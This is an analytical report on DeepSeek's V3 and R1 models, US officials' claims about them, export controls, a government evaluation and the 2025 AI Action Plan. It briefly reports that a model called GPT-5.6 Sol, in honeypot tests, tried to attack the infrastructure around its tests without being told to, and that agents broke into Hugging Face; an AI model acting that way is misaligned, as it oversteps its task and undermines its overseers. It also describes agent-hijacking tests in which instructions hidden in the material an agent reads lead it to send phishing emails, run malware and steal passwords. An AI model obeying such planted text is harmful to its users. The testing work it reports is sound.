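V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. A model that used all 671 billion for each token would have needed 18 times as many operations. R1's extra training added about 5% to the chip-hours, so the total training compute for both models was about one-thirtieth of the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order.

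Outsiders who checked the arithmetic behind these figures found it plausible, though some people doubted them. Stratechery calculated that DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could perform 3.97 × 10^18 operations a second at the low precision DeepSeek used. The chips could have done almost six times the work V3 needed in the 57 days implied by the reported hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million, and concluded that DeepSeek's results fit the known relationship between compute and model size.

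Training runs of this size also became common. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million GPU-hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained on somewhat better chips than DeepSeek's and released in 2025. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $530,000 on reinforcement learning for its M1 model, so $294,000 for R1 is not unusual either.

### Was the saving unusual?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast training methods improve. They put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

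capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. Within a family of models trained by the same recipe, b stays fixed, so the differences between large and small members reveal k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

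These numbers allow a rough check on V3. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and DeepSeek released V3 21 months after GPT-4. Six-fold yearly gains over that time would cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 by a factor of 23. DeepSeek claimed that V3 was comparable to GPT-4o, which scores 0.17 points higher than GPT-4 on the scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores up to 0.37 points higher. With that improvement included, the trend implies that training a model like V3 would take between 2.5 × 10^24 and 8.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 took 3.3 × 10^24, which is within that range.

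V3 looks far more exceptional next to Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates Llama's performance as comparable or worse, although Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek. The trend would explain only about a twofold saving in five months. But Llama uses all of its parameters for every token, which made it easy to beat on efficiency.

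The yearly rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50, depending mostly on which Llama family they used. They excluded distilled models, because a model that learns from a stronger one benefits from the stronger model's compute. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on OpenAI's answers, V3 would look more efficient than it was.

Officials could not have read this paper in January 2025, but earlier research had found a slower trend in the same direction. Anyone following that research would have expected a model like V3 to become cheap to train around that time. It was harder to predict that a Chinese company would be the one to publish it.

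### What officials said

At a House Republican retreat in Florida on January 27, Trump said that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries" and that they needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win", The Hill reported. He also said it could be "very much a positive development", because "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less" and hopefully reach "the same solution". Days earlier, he had announced a privately funded $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure.

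As Trump said, a given level of AI ability was getting cheaper. If he also meant that companies would spend less overall, he was wrong, because cheaper methods let a developer train a much better model for the same money. By 2026, four American companies planned to invest $725 billion in a single year.

White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt repeated the "wake-up call" phrase the next day and said the White House was working to "ensure American AI dominance", according to Li (2025). Her statement was about policy and did not address how DeepSeek had developed R1.

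Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, commented the most. On January 27 he posted that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's AI order, which he said had hamstrung American companies. There is little to support his claim that the order held companies back, since an American company could have trained V3 without passing the order's reporting threshold.

In a Fox News interview on January 28, Sacks said the United States was three to six months ahead and that China was catching up very quickly, according to the website of a conservative media group (MRC Free Speech America, 2025). R1 came out one to four months after the OpenAI models it resembled, the o1 preview of September 2024 and the full version of that December. Sacks's estimate was therefore reasonable, perhaps a little generous to the United States, although American labs may have had better models that they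 had not released.

Three days later he disputed DeepSeek's reported cost. Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models* quotes his post that the "widely reported $6M number is highly misleading" because it left out equipment and research and "at best describes the cost of the final training run only". DeepSeek had given nearly the same warning in its own report, so the error was mostly in how other people used the figure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's competing AI division, rightly made a similar complaint in February, telling Bloomberg that the claim was "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", according to Fortune (2025).

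Sacks also cited a new analysis that DeepSeek had spent over $1 billion on its computing cluster. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of running them at $944 million. It thought DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 of the more powerful H100s. DeepSeek shared these chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer, and they were used for trading, research and training. These are outside estimates, and DeepSeek has not published accounts that would confirm or refute them.

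The two cost figures can both be right. Suppose that $1.6 billion bought 20,000 chips that last four years. The servers then cost $400 million a year. V3's main run used about a tenth of them for 57 days, so its share is

$400 million × 0.1 × (57 ÷ 365) ≈ $6 million.

A rival could rent the chips to repeat DeepSeek's final training run for about $6 million, but building a company able to design that run would cost far more. Sacks was right to correct people who thought $6 million was enough to build a company like DeepSeek, but his larger figure doesn't show that the training run was expensive.

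Howard Lutnick went further than Sacks at his confirmation hearing on January 29, before he became commerce secretary. He told senators he did not believe DeepSeek had developed its model honestly, and accused it of stealing American technology and getting around the chip controls. The committee wanted a tough line on China, and Lutnick gave no evidence that outsiders could check.

Within two weeks of R1's release, the Navy and NASA told their staff not to use DeepSeek. These bans were easy to impose and were mainly about security, since DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to China. The same concern would justify banning a much weaker chatbot, so the bans are poor evidence of what officials thought about R1's abilities.

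### Distillation as an explanation

Sacks attributed DeepSeek's success mainly to distillation. He told Fox News that a student model can query its parent model millions of times and "mimic the reasoning process". He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models". Asked whether this was intellectual property theft, he said "It's possible", according to *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*. He expected American companies to act within months to slow down "copycat models".

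AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) noted that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence. OpenAI also declined to give details for Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025), but said that it and Microsoft had cut off accounts that tried to distill its models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid the practice, and the company had a commercial interest in portraying a cheaper rival as a copy.

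DeepSeek's researchers answered the charge during peer review, telling referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But DeepSeek conceded in the published paper that V3's training data included web pages with "a significant number" of answers written by OpenAI's models. It said it had collected them by accident while crawling the web, and that V3 might have picked up some knowledge from them indirectly.

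DeepSeek's account fits the technical evidence fairly well. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it, although Nolan pointed out that o1's visible step-by-step answers might have been enough to help. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that its training method probably worked without OpenAI examples. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the company's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". But DeepSeek has not released its training data, so nobody outside the company can rule out deliberate copying.

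| Claim | Speaker | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 is a "wake-up call" | Trump, Leavitt | Untestable | It is advice to companies |
| Companies will spend less for the same result | Trump | Correct per model, misleading overall | A given ability got cheaper, but total spending rose |
| Biden's order hamstrung American companies | Sacks | Misleading | It mostly required reports, and only above 10^26 operations |
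| The United States leads by three to six months | Sacks | Roughly correct | R1 came one to four months after comparable public models |
| DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models | Sacks | Untestable | Nobody published the evidence, and DeepSeek denies it |
| The $6 million covers only the final run | Sacks | Correct | DeepSeek had said so itself |
| DeepSeek spent over $1 billion on its cluster | Sacks | Untestable | It rests on an outside estimate |
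| DeepSeek stole American technology | Lutnick | Untestable | He offered no public proof |

In these remarks, only Trump treated cheaper training as a real change in the technology, though he drew the wrong conclusion about spending. Sacks described distillation accurately and corrected a common mistake about cost, but both points made DeepSeek's achievement seem smaller. The published trend toward more efficient training was a simpler explanation, but it was less welcome politically because no company can stop its rivals from finding better methods. The distillation theory lasted longer in policy than the cost dispute did, and Trump made distillation a national security concern in NSPM-11.

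These officials talked about R1 as a problem of industrial competition, and none of them discussed what it implied about AGI. Someone who expected AGI soon might have worried that a few million dollars of computing now bought reasoning ability that had been new four months earlier, and that anyone could download the result. The officials' focus on competition is modest evidence about their priorities in the administration's first two weeks, when they had had little time to think about the subject.

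### Did the export controls fail?

Nvidia designed the H800, which had slower connections between chips, to stay within Biden's October 2022 limits on chip sales to China. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 mainly on H800s, and people drew three different conclusions from this.

The first interpretation of R1 was that the export controls had failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that such controls cannot completely stop a country from developing models near the frontier, because better algorithms make up for some of the missing hardware. DeepSeek's engineers helped offset the H800 chip's limits by reducing the precision of their calculations and finding ways to keep chips computing while data moved between them. If the controls were meant to keep China from building any model of this quality, R1 shows that they failed.

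Others replied that the controls had barely started to work. DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally before the 2023 ban, and chips remain useful for years. On this view, R1 is better evidence of a loophole in the 2022 rules than of how well the stricter rules that replaced them work. SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s would weaken this argument if DeepSeek obtained them after the United States banned their sale to China. But the evidence for smuggling was weak. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, though Stratechery suspected that he had misread a post about "Hopper" chips, a family that includes the H800.

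Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that efficient methods made export controls on chips more important. For example, suppose an American company has 100,000 chips, a Chinese company has 10,000, and both become ten times more efficient. They can then do what 1,000,000 and 100,000 chips could do before. The American company still has a tenfold advantage, and each chip that the controls keep out of China could have done ten times as much work. Amodei had an interest in this conclusion because his company competes with DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said something similar before R1 came out. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that he said chip bans were holding his company back and that it had never been short of money.

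The same example also supports the critics. The Chinese company can now do everything the American company could do before the improvement. If 100,000 of the old chips were enough to train a model that helps amateurs build weapons, both companies can train one. Controls can therefore preserve a lead without preventing a rival from gaining any particular ability, and whether they failed depends on which of these the government wanted.

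On January 30, 2025, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House's China committee urged the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to consider restricting exports of the chips DeepSeek relied on. They also asked for tighter checks on shipments through third countries (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips*, 2025). Buchanan still supported the export controls when he spoke to Klein that March.

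The Trump administration was less consistent. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 ban, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. It probably would not have reversed itself so quickly if it had been convinced that efficiency made every chip more valuable to China, unless it thought it was getting something more valuable in return.

The view that the export controls needed time to work has held up best. The US-China Commission later named the controls as the main reason China still had much less computing power.

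### The government's own test of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, the federal testing center CAISI published the government's first detailed public comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. It compared R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the main results.

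| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Cost of use | One American model cost 35% less than V3.1 on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow planted malicious instructions |
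| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

In the hijacking tests, CAISI gave an agent a task and hid an attacker's instructions in the material it had to read. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords, all in a simulated environment. CAISI chose R1-0528 for the comparison because it was DeepSeek's most secure model.

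These tests are much better evidence than anything officials said in January, because CAISI ran the models itself and reported numbers. The private benchmarks also make it less likely that a model had seen the questions in training, but outsiders cannot repeat those tests. Some of the headline figures are also hard to interpret. An agent that is 12 times more likely to obey an attacker could do so 6% of the time instead of 0.5%, or 60% instead of 5%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to use DeepSeek.

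CAISI measured what it costs to use a model, whereas the January dispute that upset investors was about what it costs to train one. An American model can be cheaper to use even if its developer spent much more to create it. The jailbreaking result is less informative about open-weight models than about closed ones, since anyone who downloads R1 or gpt-oss can remove its refusals by fine-tuning.

Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His department called the Chinese models "adversary AI", a phrase the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) also repeated. The security results support him, but he exaggerated the performance gap. The lead of about 20% on the tasks with the largest gap is substantial, but a rival could close such a gap in months at the pace of progress Ho and colleagues measured.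 The department had also told CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, but NIST's list of key findings does not include any.

The evaluation was partly political. The White House had ordered studies of Chinese models in its AI Action Plan, and the evaluation included a test for Communist Party narratives, which doesn't measure capability. A buyer might reasonably want to know the result, but it shouldn't count in judging who is ahead. In June 2026 the administration stopped letting the center publish its model assessments, so the public lost its best official measure of the gap with China.

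CAISI's usage figures are the least consistent with Lutnick's statement. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by almost 1,000% since January 2025, even though the models were less capable and less secure than the best American ones. For many uses, developers apparently preferred a free model they could modify to one with higher scores.

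## The 2025 AI Action Plan and Trump officials on AGI

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so.

The order contains no forecast, list of dangerous capabilities, or definition of dominance. A country could dominate by selling the most chips or having the best-equipped military, without building AGI. The benefits Trump named, "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", fit almost any definition.

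### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance described AI at more length on February 11, 2025, at an international summit in Paris. He told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025), but added that this didn't mean all safety concerns should "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

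Vance ranked AI with the invention of the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). He also said overregulation could prevent "a new industrial revolution" (quoted in VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*). Steam power took decades to change most industries, so the comparison is a large claim about AI's importance but doesn't indicate how quickly AI will have its effects.

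Vance went further on jobs, saying that AI "will never replace human beings". That is hard to reconcile with AGI as most people define it, because a system that matched people at nearly all cognitive tasks could replace a great many of them at work. But Vance was making a political promise to workers.

Vance, who was promoting AI to foreign leaders, also predicted that about $700 billion would go into AI in 2028, over half of it in the United States. Four American companies alone planned to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. Some of their money was for other things, but Vance's estimate was clearly too low.

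### Counting the words in the Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, one day after the 180-day deadline. The 23-page plan has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, signed the introduction with Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

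The table counts words in the main text, leaving out the cover, the contents list and the footnotes.

| Word | Uses | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, or artificial general intelligence | 0 | |
| Superintelligence | 0 | |
| Frontier | 12 | Ten about leading AI systems or their developers, one about AI research, one about energy |
| Race | 7 | Six about AI, one about the space race |
| Risk or risks | About 15 | A third of them in one short section on testing frontier models |

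"Race" is also in the title, and all but one of its seven uses are in the introduction. The AI Action Plan uses "risk" about twice as often, mostly in the detailed sections that follow. This is probably because the introduction is a political statement by three senior officials, while the detailed sections are instructions to agencies. The number of uses of "risk" is weak evidence of the drafters' views on AI, because some concern other problems, such as smugglers diverting chips.

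The three officials also wrote in the introduction that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. They measured success in the race by size, whereas the US-China Commission had wanted the United States to be first to AGI.

### Industry, science and jobs

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio predicted an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". They said AI would help Americans discover materials, make new drugs and find new ways to harness energy, but they gave no dates. Most of these gains could come from specialized systems, such as the protein model Sullivan described in 2024, so the prediction could come true whether progress toward AGI is slow or fast.

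America's AI Action Plan is more careful in its section on science. It says that AI can already generate models of protein structures and new materials, while general-purpose models "show promise" at forming hypotheses and designing experiments. It calls these abilities "nascent" and warns that predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments, so it recommends automated laboratories that researchers can use remotely. The plan assumes that AI will soon produce ideas faster than people can check them, but does not suggest that AI will do science by itself.

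The 2025 AI Action Plan says that the main obstacle for the wider economy is often slow adoption rather than a shortage of good models, especially in large organizations and in fields like health care. It calls for a "try-first" culture. This assumes that businesses could already have been getting much more value from the models of 2025. It also suggests gradual change, since a hospital that takes five years to approve a new tool would be slow to benefit from even a sudden advance in AI.

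The AI Action Plan is inconsistent about jobs. In the introduction, the three officials promised that AI would complement Americans' work and not replace it. A few pages later, the plan recommended rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs because of AI. It also recommended a research hub at the Labor Department to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". Klein had criticized the Biden administration for not doing similar preparation. Planning for a range of scenarios is not a forecast of job losses, but it suggests that officials were not certain AI would never displace workers.

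### Systems that nobody fully understands

The 2025 AI Action Plan promotes AI but acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers know in general how a language model works but often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. The plan says this makes a model's behavior hard to predict, and therefore makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other fields where lives are at stake.

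They recommended a program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, on three problems:

- **Interpretability** means working out what happens inside a model, for example which internal features made it flag a ship as hostile.
- **Control**, as safety researchers use the word, means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause some. A developer might have a second model check every command the first one gives.
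- **Robustness** means that a model keeps working properly when someone feeds it misleading data.

The plan leaves "AI control systems" undefined, so the term may refer to something more ordinary. The plan's stated reason for the program is reliability. A commander needs to know that a targeting system will behave in the field as it did in tests, whether or not AGI is coming. But the same research would also be among the most useful if models became much more capable, because interpretability could help reveal a model that was hiding its intentions. The admission shows an understanding of a central problem in AI safety, but not an expectation that the problem would become urgent.

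### Dangers in "the near future"

The plan's clearest forecast, in its section on evaluating frontier models, is that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Its examples are cyberattacks and help with making weapons, from explosives to nuclear bombs and pathogens. The plan adds that because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This assumes that the American lead is short. If CAISI found a danger in an American model in January, for example, a rival country might have a model with the same danger by the end of the year, and testing would give officials that long to prepare.

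The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to test frontier models with their developers' cooperation. The weapons and cyber dangers it lists are essentially those in Biden's 2023 definition, but it has no direct equivalent of Biden's third example, a model that evades human control through deception. The plan also directs CAISI to examine adversaries' models for backdoors and "other malicious behavior", but gives no such instruction about American models.

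The plan's forecast held up well. In September 2026, a little over thirteen months after the plan, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its cyber abilities, and Anthropic was treating its leading models as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons. The example missing from the plan also mattered, because in July 2026 agents running on American models broke into Hugging Face.

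The AI Action Plan says AI will bring "nearly limitless potential" for cures and also new ways for malicious people to make pathogens. To control access to the materials, it calls for every institution with federal research money to order custom DNA from companies that check both the sequence and the customer. It also calls for these companies to share data. Otherwise, someone could order a third of a dangerous sequence from each of three companies, and none would see the whole sequence. The approach assumes that AI will give more people the knowledge to design a pathogen, but that they will still need to buy the physical ingredients.

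The biosecurity requirement for researchers is one of the few binding rules the AI Action Plan proposes. The plan calls for enforcing it "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", although it mainly treats regulation as an obstacle elsewhere. That officials were willing to burden researchers suggests they were really concerned about biological misuse. But people worried about laboratory-made pathogens before chatbots existed, so the requirement is weaker evidence of how capable officials expected AI to become.

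### What officials said about AGI

In May 2025, Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027* (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). In that scenario, published in April 2025, AI companies automate their own research during 2027, and competition with China discourages them from slowing down.

Zvi, who takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously, was pleasantly surprised and concluded in *AI #117*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Vance was "actually thinking about it for real". Vance may have read the scenario without believing it, but a vice president gains little politically from telling an interviewer that he has read a story in which AI might kill everyone. The remark is decent evidence that he considered the possibility worth his time, and it fits poorly with his claim that AI would never replace people.

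Sacks was much more dismissive. On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he posted that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. In the same post, reproduced in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he called predictions of job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

At an event on September 17, 2025, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, explained what the administration meant by an AI race. According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he said the race covered chips, models and applications, and that the aim was for most of the world to use American ones. Rubio had described a similar aim in July, saying in the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that he wanted the world to continue to run on American technology.

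Market share is a sensible goal if AI is a product that steadily improves, because customers who build their businesses on American chips and models will find it expensive to switch. It makes less sense as the main goal for someone who expects one country to gain a decisive advantage by building AGI first, because a rival that did so would be ahead even with 20% of the market. Krishnan's definition therefore suggests that he did not organize his work around an imminent AGI, although selling American technology abroad could also pay for building it. According to his announcement, reported by The Jerusalem Post, he held the post for another nine months, until the end of June 2026.

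Kratsios signed the plan's introduction, which contains the year's most explicit official forecasts. They include the three revolutions and the promise to workers, but no opinion on AGI.

### Sacks's argument against a rapid takeoff

A "takeoff" is a period in which AI improves itself, each version helping to build a better one. Sacks attributed to the "Doomers" the view that one model would do this so quickly that it would leave all its competitors behind and become superintelligent. He gave three reasons to think this wasn't happening:

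1. The leading models were scoring about the same on benchmarks.
2. Companies kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible if one of them were improving itself rapidly.
3. Models were specializing, for instance in coding or mathematics, and no single model was best at everything.

He called this a "Goldilocks" situation. He said five large American companies were competing, so no company or government could easily monopolize AI, and open models offered 80% to 90% of the capability for 10% to 20% of the cost. He also argued that people still had work to do, because models could not set their own objectives and needed people to give them context and check their output. Fortune (2025) treated the post mainly as a reassuring argument about the economy.

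Sacks was right in August 2025 that no company had a runaway lead. DeepSeek had shown how quickly a follower could catch up, though Sacks had attributed that mostly to distillation. But his conclusion goes beyond his evidence, because how close companies were before a takeoff is little guide to what happens during one.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one company is always three months ahead of the next. If capability doubles every year, the leader's model is about 19% more capable, and the two models look similar. If self-improvement makes capability double every month, the same lead makes its model eight times as capable. Sacks's three observations are therefore a good test of whether a takeoff has started but a poor test of whether one will start later, and *AI 2027* placed the takeoff in 2027.

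Bayes' rule gives a sense of how little they should change an observer's mind. Say the observer thinks there is a 20% chance of a rapid takeoff before 2030. Clustered models in mid-2025 are 80% likely if the takeoff is coming and 90% likely if it isn't. Seeing them lowers the estimate to

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.88 ≈ 18%.

Sacks also conflated two predictions, that AI would improve very fast and that one company would end up controlling it. Several companies could speed up at once, especially if researchers moved between them and took their methods with them. Their models would then all become far more capable while staying close to one another in ability. That would avoid a monopoly, which Sacks feared most, but it would not make the models safe.

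By late 2026 his description of the market was still largely correct. Nobody had built a single dominant AGI, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models at the frontier, and many American businesses were using cheap Chinese open-weight models that were nearly as good.

Sacks's claims about what models could not do have aged worse. In OpenAI's honeypots, GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to attack the infrastructure around its tests without being told to. Sol was still pursuing a goal that people had given it, so Sacks could say that it had not set its own objective. But a system that chooses its own targets along the way depends much less on human direction than the heavily prompted models he described. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the outside tester METR examined whether it would speed up AI research. The feedback loop at the center of takeoff forecasts, in which AI speeds up its own development,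 was therefore still an open question a year after Sacks had declared those forecasts wrong.

Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that there was no guarantee the market would stay decentralized. With these caveats, his post was a reasonable account of one month, but it was premature as a judgment on the forecasts. He also had a policy to defend, since fear of a takeoff is one of the main arguments for the regulation he opposed.

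### Does the plan ignore AGI or prepare for it?

One reading of the Action Plan is that its drafters didn't take AGI seriously. The plan never uses the term, defines victory by the size of the AI industry, and promises that AI will not replace workers. It proposes no measures, such as a power to halt a training run, for the case in which companies build systems that people cannot control. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* observes that the plan focuses mostly on near-term actions and has little long-term vision. CSET does not consider this a fault, noting that the plan adopts many suggestions from the more than 10,000 responses to a public request for ideas.

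The other reading is that they prepared for very powerful AI and left out a word that would have divided their own side. Besides the work on interpretability, weapons and biosecurity, they wanted:

- intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects
- data centers for sensitive government work that could resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors"
- plans for responding when AI systems fail
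- a guarantee that the Pentagon would get computing power first in a national emergency

The proposal on data centers is the clearest sign of how capable officials thought AI might become. The AI Action Plan justifies it partly by "the vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future". Protection against the best foreign spies is expensive, and an agency that expected AI to remain an office tool would hardly need it for that reason. But the plan also cites the need to protect secret intelligence data, which requires strong security however capable AI becomes.

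Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office in April 2025 as a senior policy adviser, gives some support to the second reading. In *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (Thompson 2026), he says his main work was to help draft the plan and its accompanying policies, including the executive orders Trump signed when he announced it. In a September 2025 interview, after leaving the government, he said his general approach was to avoid betting on one vision of the future and to prefer measures that officials would be unlikely to regret however AI developed. He argued that many steps against catastrophic risks also make ordinary products more reliable.

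That fits the text closely. The interpretability program is useful even if AI progress stalls, because the Pentagon needs dependable systems, and much more useful if progress continues. Ball opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 but supported its successor in 2025 because reasoning models had impressed him. So at least one drafter took rapid progress seriously, while Sacks, who signed the introduction, was about to call AGI overhyped. Both could accept a plan that made no forecast about AGI. Ball was describing his own approach, though, and other officials may have supported the same proposals for different reasons.

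*The AGI Mythology*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, focuses less on what officials believed than on what they did. It argues that both Biden and Trump used investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead in a race to AGI. This fairly describes one effect of the plan, since faster permits and more electricity help a company trying to build AGI as much as one that sells office software. But an official can want those things without expecting AGI, so the argument doesn't settle which reading is right.

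The AI Action Plan includes no funding, which would have been better evidence of what the administration expected from AI. The plan gives CAISI a part in more than a dozen proposed actions, from testing frontier models to setting security standards for data centers, but Congress left the center's budget unchanged for 2026. Some of the work did go ahead, as CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek ten weeks after the plan. On balance, the plan prepared for AI that would soon be more dangerous, but the administration as a whole did not prepare for AI that could do most people's jobs.

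### The "earliest days"

Trump and his advisers often described AI as young when they argued against regulating it. The Action Plan called AI too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump wrote that the country was still in the "earliest days" of a technological revolution.

The phrase implies that most of the progress is still to come, but it is consistent with AGI arriving in three years or in thirty. If AI changes slowly, lawmakers can wait to see which problems appear. If capabilities double every few months, the early days will be short, and a state that waits two years for evidence may be regulating a very different technology. Trump used the phrase only to support waiting. Sacks was making a similar case in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race.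 Five months later, Trump ordered classified tests of new models' cyber abilities.

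## What the Genesis Mission order claims about science

In Executive Order 14363 of November 24, 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission and told the Energy Department to build a national AI platform for scientists. The order was much more confident about what AI would do for research than the AI Action Plan, which four months earlier had called AI's ability to form hypotheses and design experiments "nascent".

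### Facts, forecasts and goals

This table sorts the main claims in the order, as the Federal Register printed it.

| Claim | Type | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| America is in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI | Statement of fact | Depends on the meaning of dominance |
| Federal scientific datasets are the world's largest collection | Statement of fact | Compare them with other countries' data |
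| The mission will "dramatically accelerate scientific discovery" | Forecast | No measure or date |
| It will "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research | Forecast | No measure or date |
| AI agents will test hypotheses and automate research workflows | Goal | See whether the platform does this |
| The department will "seek to demonstrate" a first working version | Goal | Due within 270 days |

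Trump gave no evidence for the claim about datasets, although the plan depends on it. Technology companies can buy more chips than the government can, but they don't have decades of results from federal laboratories.

The mission's best-known goal, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", comes from a press release issued the same day as the order, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). It is not in the order itself. By December the department was promising to double the productivity of science and engineering "investments", according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). If the country doubled both its research spending and its discoveries, it might meet the first target but not the second.

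Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, later used the stricter version. In MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, he says the United States spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that the mission aims to double what it gets for that money. Companies spend most of the trillion, so the department would have to change research at drug makers and chip designers as well as at its own laboratories.

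### How a result would pass through the platform

Trump told the department to connect federal datasets, national laboratory supercomputers, commercial cloud services, AI models trained for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots run experiments. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, would move work between them.

One project that the department later chose, AXIS, shows what this could look like. Its researchers want better ways to extract rare-earth elements. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*, chemical language models will propose molecules, and scientists will test them with laboratory experiments and neutron measurements. On a finished platform, with invented numbers, the work might go as follows:

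1. A chemist asks an agent for molecules that grip one rare-earth element and release it when someone applies a voltage.
2. The agent searches federal datasets for related measurements.
3. A chemical model proposes 10,000 candidates.
4. Simulations on a supercomputer eliminate all but 100.
5. A robotic laboratory makes and tests those 100, and scientists study the best ones with neutron beams.
6. The results, including the failures, go back into the dataset and improve the next proposals.

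Gil called this a "closed-loop system". The loop can't go faster than its slowest step. If the robots test five molecules a day, the fifth step takes 20 days, even if the model produces its 10,000 candidates in a minute.

### What the department delivered by August 21, 2026

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify the computers and networks available |
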